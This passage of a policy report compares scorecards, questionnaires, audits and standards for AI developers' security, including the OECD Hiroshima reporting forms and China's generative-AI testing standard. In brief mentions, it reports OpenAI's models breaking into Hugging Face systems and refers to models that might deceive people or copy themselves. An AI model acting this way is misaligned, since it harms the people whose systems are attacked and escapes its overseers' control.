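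The study also estimates what a developer would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 51% in the abstract and 54% in the results section. The ceilings for the four dimensions in the results are 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%, which average 54%. The abstract's figure comes from using 28%, the best single developer's score, instead of 39% for risk analysis. Either way, the ceiling is about three times the median of 18%.

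A reader can redo most of this arithmetic but much less of the index's, because each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute publishes the evidence, the averages and the letter grades. On its scale, an A+ is worth 4.3 points, a B 3.0 and an F 0.

Scores are rounded down to letter grades, so a small difference near a boundary can change the grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions with a score of 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven experts graded all six domains and every grade counted equally, OpenAI would have needed three of the 42 grades to be one step higher to keep its C+. Meta rose from D to D+ with 1.32, just over the boundary of 1.3. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C for both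 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although their scores differed by 0.27 points, far more than the 0.02 OpenAI needed for a C+.

### Silence, zeros and default points

A company can score 0 in the White House study either because it lacks a control or because it has not published evidence of one. The companies had never promised to publish anything about seven of the eight commitments, including weight security.

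The scorers counted only information that a company had released itself and ignored leaks and press reports. They marked OpenAI's insider threat programme "No evidence found", and beside that entry they cite an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The article suggests that OpenAI is at least working on the problem, but the scorers gave no point for it.

Wang and colleagues argue that the rule is fair because it lets each company control its own score. They add that the companies made their commitments in public and have endorsed transparency in general. They concede that full openness about how a company protects its weights could undermine that protection, but reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose as much without harm.

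This argument is good for each disclosure alone but weaker for all three together, because no company earned credit for all three on published evidence. Even so, each indicator requires only a general fact, and fourteen companies, not counting Palantir, had not shown publicly that they ran an insider threat programme for their AI systems.

Apart from Palantir's default credit, all the points for weight security went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. They earned 8 of a possible 18 points, and the other ten companies earned none. The members may have better security because they have more valuable models to protect. They may also publish more because they have larger policy teams and more contact with governments. Public documents are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

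Default points create the opposite problem. The commitment on watermarking, the marking of AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them, had the highest average score, at 92%. Many companies met it by default because they make no models that produce images or sound. Among the eight that do, the average was still 84%. Default points matter more for weight security, where they account for more than a quarter of the higher total. Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should tailor such commitments to what each company does, since some signatories largely do not build models.

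Stelling and colleagues give a framework zero on any topic it omits, but they leave out companies that published no framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Inflection AI, had promised a framework but not published one. Counting all six as zero would lower the median score from 18% to 13.5%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of what frameworks contain, but it makes the industry look better than it would in a study of which companies kept their promise. The index includes Mistral and gives it the lowest score.

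The institute fills gaps in company disclosures mainly by surveying the companies about matters they seldom publish, such as how they test models before release. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey in 2026.

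The five companies that answered the survey also hold the top five places in the index. This is probably partly because companies with good answers have more reason to give them. Answering can also raise a company's grade, since the survey supplies evidence and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai, the lowest-ranked company that answered, finished one hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, the highest-ranked company that did not.

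### Judgement, and writing to the rubric

Yes-or-no indicators reduce the room for judgement but do not remove it. In the White House study, two scorers independently marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. About half of the final scores were 1, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and full agreement. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion, and attributes many of them to the vague wording of the commitments and to uneven detail in the companies' documents.

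Stelling and colleagues also accept that reasonable evaluators could differ. One researcher initially scored three of the four dimensions, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The team published the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a developer that disputes a score can point to the exact passage. The index's grades are harder to challenge in detail because, although its experts write justifications, outsiders cannot trace a grade back to the weights behind it.

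Companies can also use a published rubric to decide what to write. The framework study gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", because one purpose of a framework is to commit a company before a risk arises. A developer could therefore raise its score by changing its wording. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage promises made mainly for reputation, and that they may overrate a company that writes in detail but follows through badly. xAI, for instance, committed in its framework to share test results, but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports them.

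A California law makes empty promises riskier by allowing fines when a large developer breaks its own framework, and independent audits could do the same by comparing what a company publishes with what it does. But the prospect of a fine also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, which would lower its score without making its security worse.

SaferAI, the organisation behind the framework study, helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall and had the best score for security targets. The study discloses this twice. It is not evidence of favouritism, since readers can check the quotations, but it suggests how much a company can gain by drafting with people who know what the scorers want. SaferAI's help may have improved the framework, but a better framework does not necessarily mean that G42's security is better.

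Wang and colleagues gave only Anthropic a point for having an insider threat programme. The point shows that a programme exists, not how well it works, and in August 2026 Anthropic admitted that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders. Stelling and colleagues note a similar limit in their own work. They score whether a framework describes a process, but cannot tell whether the process is any good.

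One way to test scorecards is to compare them, and on security they agree only in part. Amazon earned one of three points for weight security in the White House study, behind Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but finished well ahead of all three for security measures in the framework study. Amazon may have published more after December 2024. The framework study also gives credit for length and technical detail, which yes-or-no indicators cannot do.

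Overall rankings differ too. Stelling and colleagues score Meta at 21%, just above Google DeepMind at 20%, while the index places Google DeepMind well ahead. They attribute such differences to scope, because other assessments also count safety research and test reports. They also found Google's framework more heavily hedged than Meta's. Their explanation is fair, but it means that a customer or minister who asks which company is safer may get different answers from different scorecards.

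The institute's reviewers are more sceptical of documents in general. They found that public reassurances from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behaviour or the legislation they supported, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. If so, the framework study's scores are best read as a measure of what outsiders could hold a company to. Stelling and colleagues similarly describe the current frameworks as better suited to companies' internal use than to external accountability.

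### Documents published since

The White House scores predate Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and Google's current Frontier Safety Framework. A new search might still result in some of the same zeros, but the 17% average is for 2024 and cannot be used to judge how much developers disclose today.

The framework study is also partly out of date because it scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the lists of controls for future models. Dropping those lists would probably lower Anthropic's security score under a rubric that rewards measures specified in advance.

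By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The institute's reviewers still found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. A scorecard that counts disclosures would reflect the fuller frameworks but not the weakened pledges.

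The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's admission in August and OpenAI's models breaking into systems at Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues released their search scripts and sources under an open licence, so another team could repeat the weight-security search on the 2026 documents with little effort.

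## Voluntary questionnaires with public answers: the G7 framework and the Cloud Security Alliance registry

Outside scorers have to search a company's publications for evidence, and each team looks for different things. With a shared questionnaire, companies all answer the same questions, and their answers are in one place. The OECD has run one for AI developers since 7 February 2025, on behalf of the G7 group of large democracies.

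The questionnaire grew out of the G7's 2023 summit in Hiroshima, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The sixth of the code's eleven actions is to invest in strong security controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether organisations were adopting the code. Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under its name.

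### The security questions and OpenAI's answers

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections with 39 questions, most of which organisations answer in their own words. The table shows the eight questions in the section on risk management and information security, with the answers from OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025).

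| Question | What it asks | OpenAI's answer in brief |
|---|---|---|
| a | Steps against risks and vulnerabilities throughout a system's life | Tests at every stage, including simulated attacks by SpecterOps, a security firm |
| b | How test results lead to action | Findings can lead to retraining or new safeguards |
| c | Whether and how testing takes place in secure environments | Yes, for unreleased models, sensitive data and some simulated attacks |
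| d | Data quality and harmful bias | Filters on training data, mitigations after training |
| e | Protection of intellectual property | Filters against pirated content, opt-outs for website owners |
| f | Privacy | Removal of personal data, controls for users |
| g | Operational, cyber and physical security | See below |
| h | Vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, including after release | A register of risks with a named owner for each |

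Only some of these questions concern the protection of models and systems. An answer to question e, for instance, was about other people's copyright. Most of the security material is in question g, whose five parts cover cybersecurity risks, the protection of trade secrets such as unreleased model weights, how vulnerabilities are handled, how often security is reviewed and whether there is an insider threat programme.

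OpenAI answered that it gives access to unreleased weights only to people whose roles require it. It said it keeps the weights in infrastructure with physical protection, cryptography, real-time monitoring, layered network defences and supply chain controls. It also reported having a dedicated insider threat team and an independent audit of its security measures at least once a year.

Nearly all of this describes controls in place. OpenAI did not say how many people have access, what kind of attacker its defences should stop, who the auditor was or what the result of any test was. It also listed six measures for securing AI infrastructure, such as trusted computing for AI chips, but wrote only that it had "published" them, so a reader cannot tell which ones it had put into operation.

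OpenAI's April 2025 answer still added to the public record. Wang and colleagues had given the company no point for an insider threat programme, but under their rules this answer would probably have earned OpenAI that point and full marks for weight security.

By contrast, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question g by referring readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website, without describing any controls. This saves the company from maintaining two accounts of the same thing, but readers can no longer compare companies side by side. Anthropic can also change the linked page without filing a new report, which makes the report a weaker record of what the company said at the time.

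### What the OECD found in the first answers

Nineteen organisations had reported by April 2025, and a twentieth followed in May. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, written by Perset and Fialho Esposito for the OECD, analysed those 20 reports that September. Summarising the results, OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It pointed to increasingly sophisticated risk evaluation methods, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, and AI tools that help examine how models behave.

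Larger developers tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones focused on specific risks and shared information directly in client contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Clients may therefore know more about a small developer's security than its public report shows.

Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the answers also varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. This variation makes the OECD's more encouraging conclusion hard to assess. The OECD's analysis can show that companies describe more sophisticated methods, but not that they use them well. The organisations also volunteered, so they were probably more confident about their practices than those that did not take part.

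Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, found that preparing a first-round report was useful to companies both internally and externally, and that the flexible format let very different organisations take part. But this flexibility also made the reports harder to compare and left it unclear who they were for and how to use them.

### From free text to tick boxes

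On 28 May 2026 the OECD replaced the form with the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which combines tick boxes and written answers. Organisations first state whether they develop models, build applications on them or put systems into use, and each question is marked with the roles it suits.

The section on security now runs from question 7 to question 14. In question 7, developers describe the practices they use at each of six stages in a system's life. Question 8 lists 15 precautions for testing, such as disconnecting a test environment from outside networks. Questions 9 and 10 cover intellectual property and privacy, and questions 12 and 13 cover vulnerabilities and monitoring after release. Question 14 covers AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some independence.

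Question 11 is the one on cybersecurity. Leaving aside "other" and a box for duties that a contract passes to a supplier, it offers 23 measures in four groups:

- **Governance (8):** for example, modelling threats specific to AI, and plans for responding to incidents.
- **Technical controls (6):** for example, multifactor login, encryption, and limits on physical access to servers.
- **Sensitive assets (5):** for example, secure storage of model weights, and logs of who uses them.
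- **Insiders (4):** for example, screening before employment, and monitoring for suspicious activity.

The boxes make developers' answers easier to compare. If enough developers complete the form, anyone can count how many report screening staff before hiring and see when a company stops ticking a box from one year to the next. Under the old form, a reader had to decide whether two differently worded paragraphs described the same control.

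The loss of detail is clearest where OpenAI's 2025 answers have a matching box.

| Subject | OpenAI's answer in 2025 | Nearest box in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Only people whose roles require it | Access limited by role or need to know |
| Storage of weights | Five kinds of protection | Weights, datasets and algorithms in secure environments |
| Review of security | Continuous, with an outside audit at least yearly | Regular review of security measures |
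| Insiders | A dedicated team for prevention, detection and response | Monitoring for unauthorised access; a procedure for escalating concerns |

The first version asked how often a company reviewed its security, whereas the box requires only that it do so "regularly". Qualifiers also make some boxes easy to tick. One covers encryption "as appropriate", and another specialised security hardware "where feasible". A developer that gives 20 people access to its weights and one that gives 2,000 could both truthfully tick the box on limiting access by role, if all those people had job-related reasons for access.

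Question 11 mentions contractors in only one box, which covers confidentiality agreements. Such agreements do little to stop outsiders from using a contractor's login, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview.

The form assigns no points, and adding up the ticks would be a mistake. Staff training on cybersecurity is listed under both governance and insider measures, so one course could earn two ticks. Access logging is also listed twice. At one point per tick, insider measures would make up only 4 of 23 points, or 17%.

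Question 11 ends with a written question asking organisations to describe their main security measures and identify those specific to their most sensitive assets, so developers can restore the lost detail if they choose. But organisations can also skip the boxes and describe their overall approach under "other". If many large developers do so, the new answers will be only slightly easier to compare than the old ones.

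### From a control to evidence: the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, has a much longer list, the AI Controls Matrix, which reportedly contains 243 controls in 18 domains. Under a programme called STAR for AI, a company can answer a questionnaire based on the matrix and publish its answers in the alliance's registry. Level 1 is this published self-assessment, and level 2 involves an outside audit. Customers therefore need to check a listed company's level to see whether it has had an outside audit.

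The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, released in June 2026, set out how an auditor should examine companies that develop and train models. One control, AIS-04, requires a secure process for developing software, from design to operation. If a questionnaire asked only whether the company has such a process, a self-assessor could easily answer yes based on a policy document.

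The guidelines ask the auditor for much more:

1. Interview the people who lead model development about how they build security into training, validation and distribution.
2. Read the policies, and check that they name an accountable official and that the company reviews them at least once a year.
3. Obtain a full inventory of the models that the company developed or changed during the audit period, and compare it with the logs of training jobs.
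4. Choose a sample of models and look for proof that staff followed the policies, such as threat models, scan reports and records of repairs.
5. Check that security controls cover a model's whole life, including its retirement.
6. Check that testing includes attacks specific to AI, which ordinary software tests miss.
7. Check that the company signs the weights and other model files, tracks their versions and validates them before deployment.

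Without the inventory in step 3, a company could show the auditor only its best-documented models. If its register lists 34 models but the logs show that it trained 40, the six missing models may be harmless experiments or powerful internal models that nobody put through the security process. The auditor can ask about them only after comparing the register with the logs.

Signing, in step 7, helps detect tampering. In a typical digital signature, software computes a short fingerprint of the weights file, and the developer signs it with a secret key. Before deployment, the software computes the fingerprint again. If an attacker has changed even one number in the file, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ. Signing does not prevent theft or protect against a backdoor planted before the developer signed the file.

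The guidelines are more detailed for some controls than for others. AIS-04 has seven steps, several of them long, while AIS-08, on the interfaces through which other software reaches a model, has only two, even though its scope includes protection against model theft. Auditors also have to use their own judgement, as the guidelines state, because the technology and its regulation change quickly. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same control with quite different rigour. Even so, an audit that followed the guidelines would produce far better evidence than a ticked box, because it tests whether a company did what its policy requires.

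### The European baseline standard

A company can also assess itself against a formal standard, such as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. It grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

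The standard has 13 principles, each divided into more specific provisions.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Awareness of threats; security as a design goal; management of risks; human responsibility |
| Development | Protection of assets; secure infrastructure; secure supply chain; documentation; testing |
| Deployment | Communication with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | Updates and patches; monitoring of the system's behaviour |
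| End of life | Proper disposal of data and models |

The principle on assets comes closest to covering the protection of model weights. Including disposal is useful because an old copy of a model on a forgotten server can be as valuable to a thief as the current copy. However, the standard applies to AI systems in general and describes its requirements as a baseline, so meeting them would not show that a frontier developer could withstand an attack by a state.

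To use the standard for self-assessment, a company would record its evidence for each provision. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so the company would need to report the two separately. Otherwise it could hide a missed requirement behind a long list of recommendations it had followed.

EN 304 223 has no section on scoring or publishing results. It refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for demonstrating conformity. TS 104 216 explains how to evaluate an AI system against the provisions, and a separate guide, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to implement them. If a company says only that it "follows EN 304 223", a customer therefore doesn't learn much. The customer would also need to know which system was assessed, when, by whom, and which provisions the system failed.

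### Who takes part and who checks

The first argument for these schemes is that they cost little, because a company can answer a questionnaire from information it should already have, and nobody has to pass a law or appoint inspectors. The *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that participants in the G7 scheme also saw several internal benefits. The evidence on cost is still thin, but the new form includes a request for estimates of the staff time and money that organisations spend on compliance. If enough of them answer, the OECD will be able to test whether the cost is low.

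The schemes also help create a shared vocabulary. The G7 questionnaire refers to widely used security standards, and ETSI lists the Hiroshima code among the documents behind its own standard. A developer that has organized its evidence for one scheme can reuse much of it for another. Common terms would make a later law or audit easier to design, even if nobody checks the first answers.

The G7 framework is weaker on participation, and its participant total is a poor measure of how much of the frontier industry has reported. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that want to take part, counted 25 participants on 1 May 2026. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school in South Korea, but not Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

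The new version attracted more organisations. In its launch notice, OECD (2026) named 55 that had pledged to complete it, and its public list shows 35 reports from October and November 2026. Ten came from France, which hosted the launch and had no participants before it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed again. But only about 20 of the 55 had a new report on the list by the end of November. Mistral AI was among those that had not yet reported. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so a late one does not break the pledge.

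This growth mostly serves the OECD's aim of including smaller firms and companies that use AI without developing models. It helps less with concerns about theft of the most capable models, because only a few companies have them. For those concerns, one detailed report from xAI would be more useful than 20 from firms that pay to use other companies' models.

The lack of checking is a more serious weakness. The OECD says it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports, and that submitting organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy. It also says that recognition under the scheme does not certify that a company follows the code. The first form did ask organisations to confirm that their answers were accurate and truthful to the best of their knowledge. If someone discovered a false answer, the company might still get into trouble with customers, investors or a consumer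 protection agency.

The OECD also tells organisations to leave out confidential and sensitive information. This excludes much of the evidence that would show whether a control works, such as penetration test results. An auditor can review such evidence privately, as happens at level 2 of STAR for AI, though audits differ in how much assurance they provide.

Even unchecked answers are useful, because people can compare them with later events. OpenAI stated in April 2025 that it tested unreleased models in environments with restricted access and monitoring. That answer may have been true even though its models later broke into systems at Hugging Face, since a monitored environment can fail. Because the answer is in writing, customers and regulators can ask what the restrictions covered and what OpenAI has changed.

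## China's numerical tests for generative AI services

China sets pass marks for developers, whereas the voluntary questionnaires let them describe their security in their own words. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English in May 2026 as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

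Most of the pass marks concern a model's content rather than its protection against attacks. The Chinese word *anquan*, used throughout the standard, means both "safety" and "security". CSET usually translates it as "safety", because the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. But the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has "security" in its official English title. When a Chinese service meets a 90% mark under "basic security requirements", the figure is the share of the model's sampled answers that contained no prohibited or harmful content, but a reader could easily think it describes the service's defences against hackers.

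### The 31 risks and the pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. To test a model's output, a developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender or age | 50 |
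| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so in a bank of 2,000 the developer chooses the subjects of the other 870. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise concluded that political censorship was the standard's bottom line. The final text supports that reading, because the first two groups get the most questions per risk, and the list of blocked keywords and the bank of questions to refuse have to cover only those two groups.

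A developer must also sample each source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. "Illegal" and "unhealthy" mainly refer to the first four groups of risks.

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
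| Filtered training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model output, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model output, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
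| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

One refusal test uses questions a model should refuse and the other uses questions it should answer, so a model that refused everything would pass the first but fail the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which an overly cautious model might refuse. Each test has its own bank of at least 500 questions.

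The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes unwanted answers. It allows one bad answer in ten, but users of a well-filtered service should see far fewer.

The score is also an average over all the risks, and the standard sets no minimum for any single risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on each of three risks, including terrorism. A model that failed all 150 of those questions and answered the rest acceptably would score 92.5% on the bank and almost certainly pass.

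Only the 5% and 90% rules are in the main text. The sample sizes, question bank sizes and other pass marks are in Appendix B, which is labelled "for reference". The standard's predecessor was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), issued by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It was stricter, as it required specific sample sizes and pass marks for training data, outputs and refusals. The 2025 text has a higher formal status but is still a "recommended" standard, which is not legally binding in itself.

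### The security items

The standard also has some requirements that protect models and systems. Appendix B explains how an assessor should check each of them.

| Requirement | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Regular audits of development frameworks, code and other components | Written rules, audit records and records of repairs |
| Regular checks of the model for backdoors | A technical plan and records of checks |
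| Monitoring of inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks | Monitoring systems and logs |
| Separation of the environments for training and running models | Physical or logical separation |
| Backups and recovery plans for data, models and tools | Written plans, backup files and logs |

None of these items has a numerical pass mark. They indicate whether controls are in place, whereas the content figures are test results. A developer can satisfy the item on backdoors with records showing that it looked for them and dealt with any it found. The standard doesn't specify how often to look, what method to use or what share of planted backdoors the method should catch. The separation between training and public use can also be fairly weak, since placing them in different virtual networks counts.

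The standard gives little attention to theft of model weights. It requires developers to separate environments to prevent data leaks and improper access, but it does not limit how many employees can copy the weights or specify what kind of attacker a developer should withstand. A Chinese developer could pass every test and still be at any of RAND's lower security levels.

The 2025 text added the backdoor checks but dropped TC260's earlier requirement that developers assess the security of supply for their chips, software, tools and computing power. That requirement focused on continuity and stability, so it was at least as much about shortages as about tampering. The 2025 text also dropped a recommendation to use chips with secure boot, which lets a machine start only software that it can verify. It also omits an instruction to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or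 help to create malware and biological weapons.

### What a sample of 1,000 questions can show

Suppose a model's true rate of acceptable answers is 88%, two points below the pass mark. The developer draws *n* questions at random from a very large pool, and each answer has an 88% chance of being acceptable. The number of acceptable answers then follows a binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* is

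C(*n*, *k*) × 0.88ᵏ × 0.12ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. With 1,000 questions, the model passes if at least 900 answers are acceptable. Adding the probabilities from 900 to 1,000 gives 2.7%. With 100 questions, it needs at least 90, and the probabilities from 90 to 100 add up to 33.4%. The same calculation for two better models shows that a small sample also causes the opposite error.

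| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing with 1,000 questions | Chance of passing with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.7% | 33.4% |
| 90% | 53% | 58% |
| 92% | 99% | 82% |

With 100 questions, the substandard model passes a third of the time, and a model two percentage points above the pass mark fails nearly a fifth of the time. A pass mark therefore means little without a sample size, but the standard puts the 90% pass mark in its main text and the 1,000-question sample size in an appendix for reference. This is a weakness, because a developer that tested only 100 questions could argue that it had met the requirement, though a regulator might well reject the argument.

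Passing a test of even 1,000 questions does not prove that at least 90% of a model's answers are acceptable, because a model whose true rate is exactly 90% passes about half the time. A regulator that wanted such a model to pass no more than one time in twenty would have to raise the pass mark to about 91.6% with 1,000 questions, or to 96% with 100.

Repeated attempts weaken the test further. A developer that tested the unchanged 88% model ten times, each time with a fresh sample of 1,000, would have about a 24% chance of passing at least once. With samples of 100, the chance would be about 98%. The standard does not require developers to report earlier failures.

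These figures change somewhat if the question bank is small. If a bank has 2,000 questions and the model would answer 88% of them acceptably, a sample of 1,000 covers half the bank, and the chance of passing falls to about 0.4%. But a more precise score is only useful if the questions are good. Each developer writes its own questions, so 95% at one company may reflect easier questions than 91% at another, and a larger sample cannot correct for that.

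### From self-assessment to filing

The standard matters because Article 17 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. It applies to services offered to the public that have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the requirement generally covers all public chatbots and image generators, and some industry insiders said it had reached products meant only for businesses.

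TC260 let the provider carry out the assessment itself or hire a third party. If the provider did it, at least three people had to sign the report: the provider's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. The assessor marked each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". The 2025 standard leaves out the signature requirement and the rule on who may carry out the assessment, though it is also meant as a reference for outside evaluators.

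In practice, developers test themselves. While the standard was still a draft, Bit Wise reported that essentially none had hired a third party to run the tests. A market for help with the paperwork has since developed. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes sellers on the shopping site Taobao who quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a filing. One offered to write the documents in 15 working days but left the client to improve the model. It promised a full refund if the authorities rejected the documents, so it had a financial stake in approval and was not an independent assessor.

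The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the procedure:

1. The company gets the filing form from the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares a report, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
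3. It submits these with test accounts for the model, some with its extra moderation switched on and some without.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it or the documents and tries again.
5. The national office reviews the documents again, carries out its own technical review and issues a filing number.

The accounts without moderation let officials see the raw output that the 90% rule applies to. Officials do not have to use the developer's questions, and they have not published their own. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. The lawyers agreed that content would be the main concern, and some said the regulator had outsourced its tests to other agencies. The process could involve several rounds of retraining, and ChinaTalk puts the usual review time at two to five months.

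Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Guangzhou's procedure fits Sheehan's account better, at least for companies with their own models.

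A service that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter local registration, for which the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau does not require an assessment report. This avoids testing the same model hundreds of times, but the original model's filing would not show weaknesses in the new service itself, such as in how it stores users' data.

Customers can learn that a service passed, but not how well it did or what it got wrong, because the Cyberspace Administration of China does not publish scores, test questions or failed applications. Its November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered ones by 31 October. At the end of 2025 there were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Services already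 online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

### Enforcement and training for the test

CSET's translators are unsure how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard calls for a new internal assessment after every "important" update but does not define "important", so a company that updates its model every few weeks has a reason to call most updates minor.

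Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the training data requirements on copyright and on tracing where data came from are especially hard to enforce. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and hide it. An official who has only a test account cannot see what data the model was trained on.

Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, as saying that provincial offices often want better results than the standard requires. NetEase recommended refusing at least 97% of forbidden questions, instead of 95%, and preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. The higher refusal rate makes statistical sense, because a model that truly refuses 93% of forbidden questions would pass the 95% test about one time in ten with a sample of 300.

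Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the regulator may take services offline if they skip filing, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. App stores must check compliance before they list a service. Many local governments also require filing before they will pay rewards or subsidise computing power.

A developer can train its model on the test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. It does not require the developer to reserve any questions for the final assessment. A model trained on the same questions could score 98% and still give bad answers to new ones. Monthly updates to the question bank help only if the new questions differ substantially from the old ones.

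The incentive has already created a business for specialised agencies. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, compares them to test-prep services for a 2,000-question exam. The comparison is apt, though 2,000 is the minimum size of the developer's own question bank, not the length of an official exam. The tests are also easier than real misuse in one respect, because nobody has to try to trick the model. Bit Wise pointed out that the draft required only scored answers to questions, and the final version does not add a requirement to try to trick the model.

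The regulator's own tests are the best protection against this, because a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. They work much less well for the security items, because chatting with a model can reveal forbidden content but not whether the developer audits its code or keeps its training servers separate. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, relaying a Financial Times report, says that officials also examine training data and safety procedures. Unless officials inspect the company's systems, the regulator depends on the company's own account for security in the narrow sense.

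### Changes in 2026

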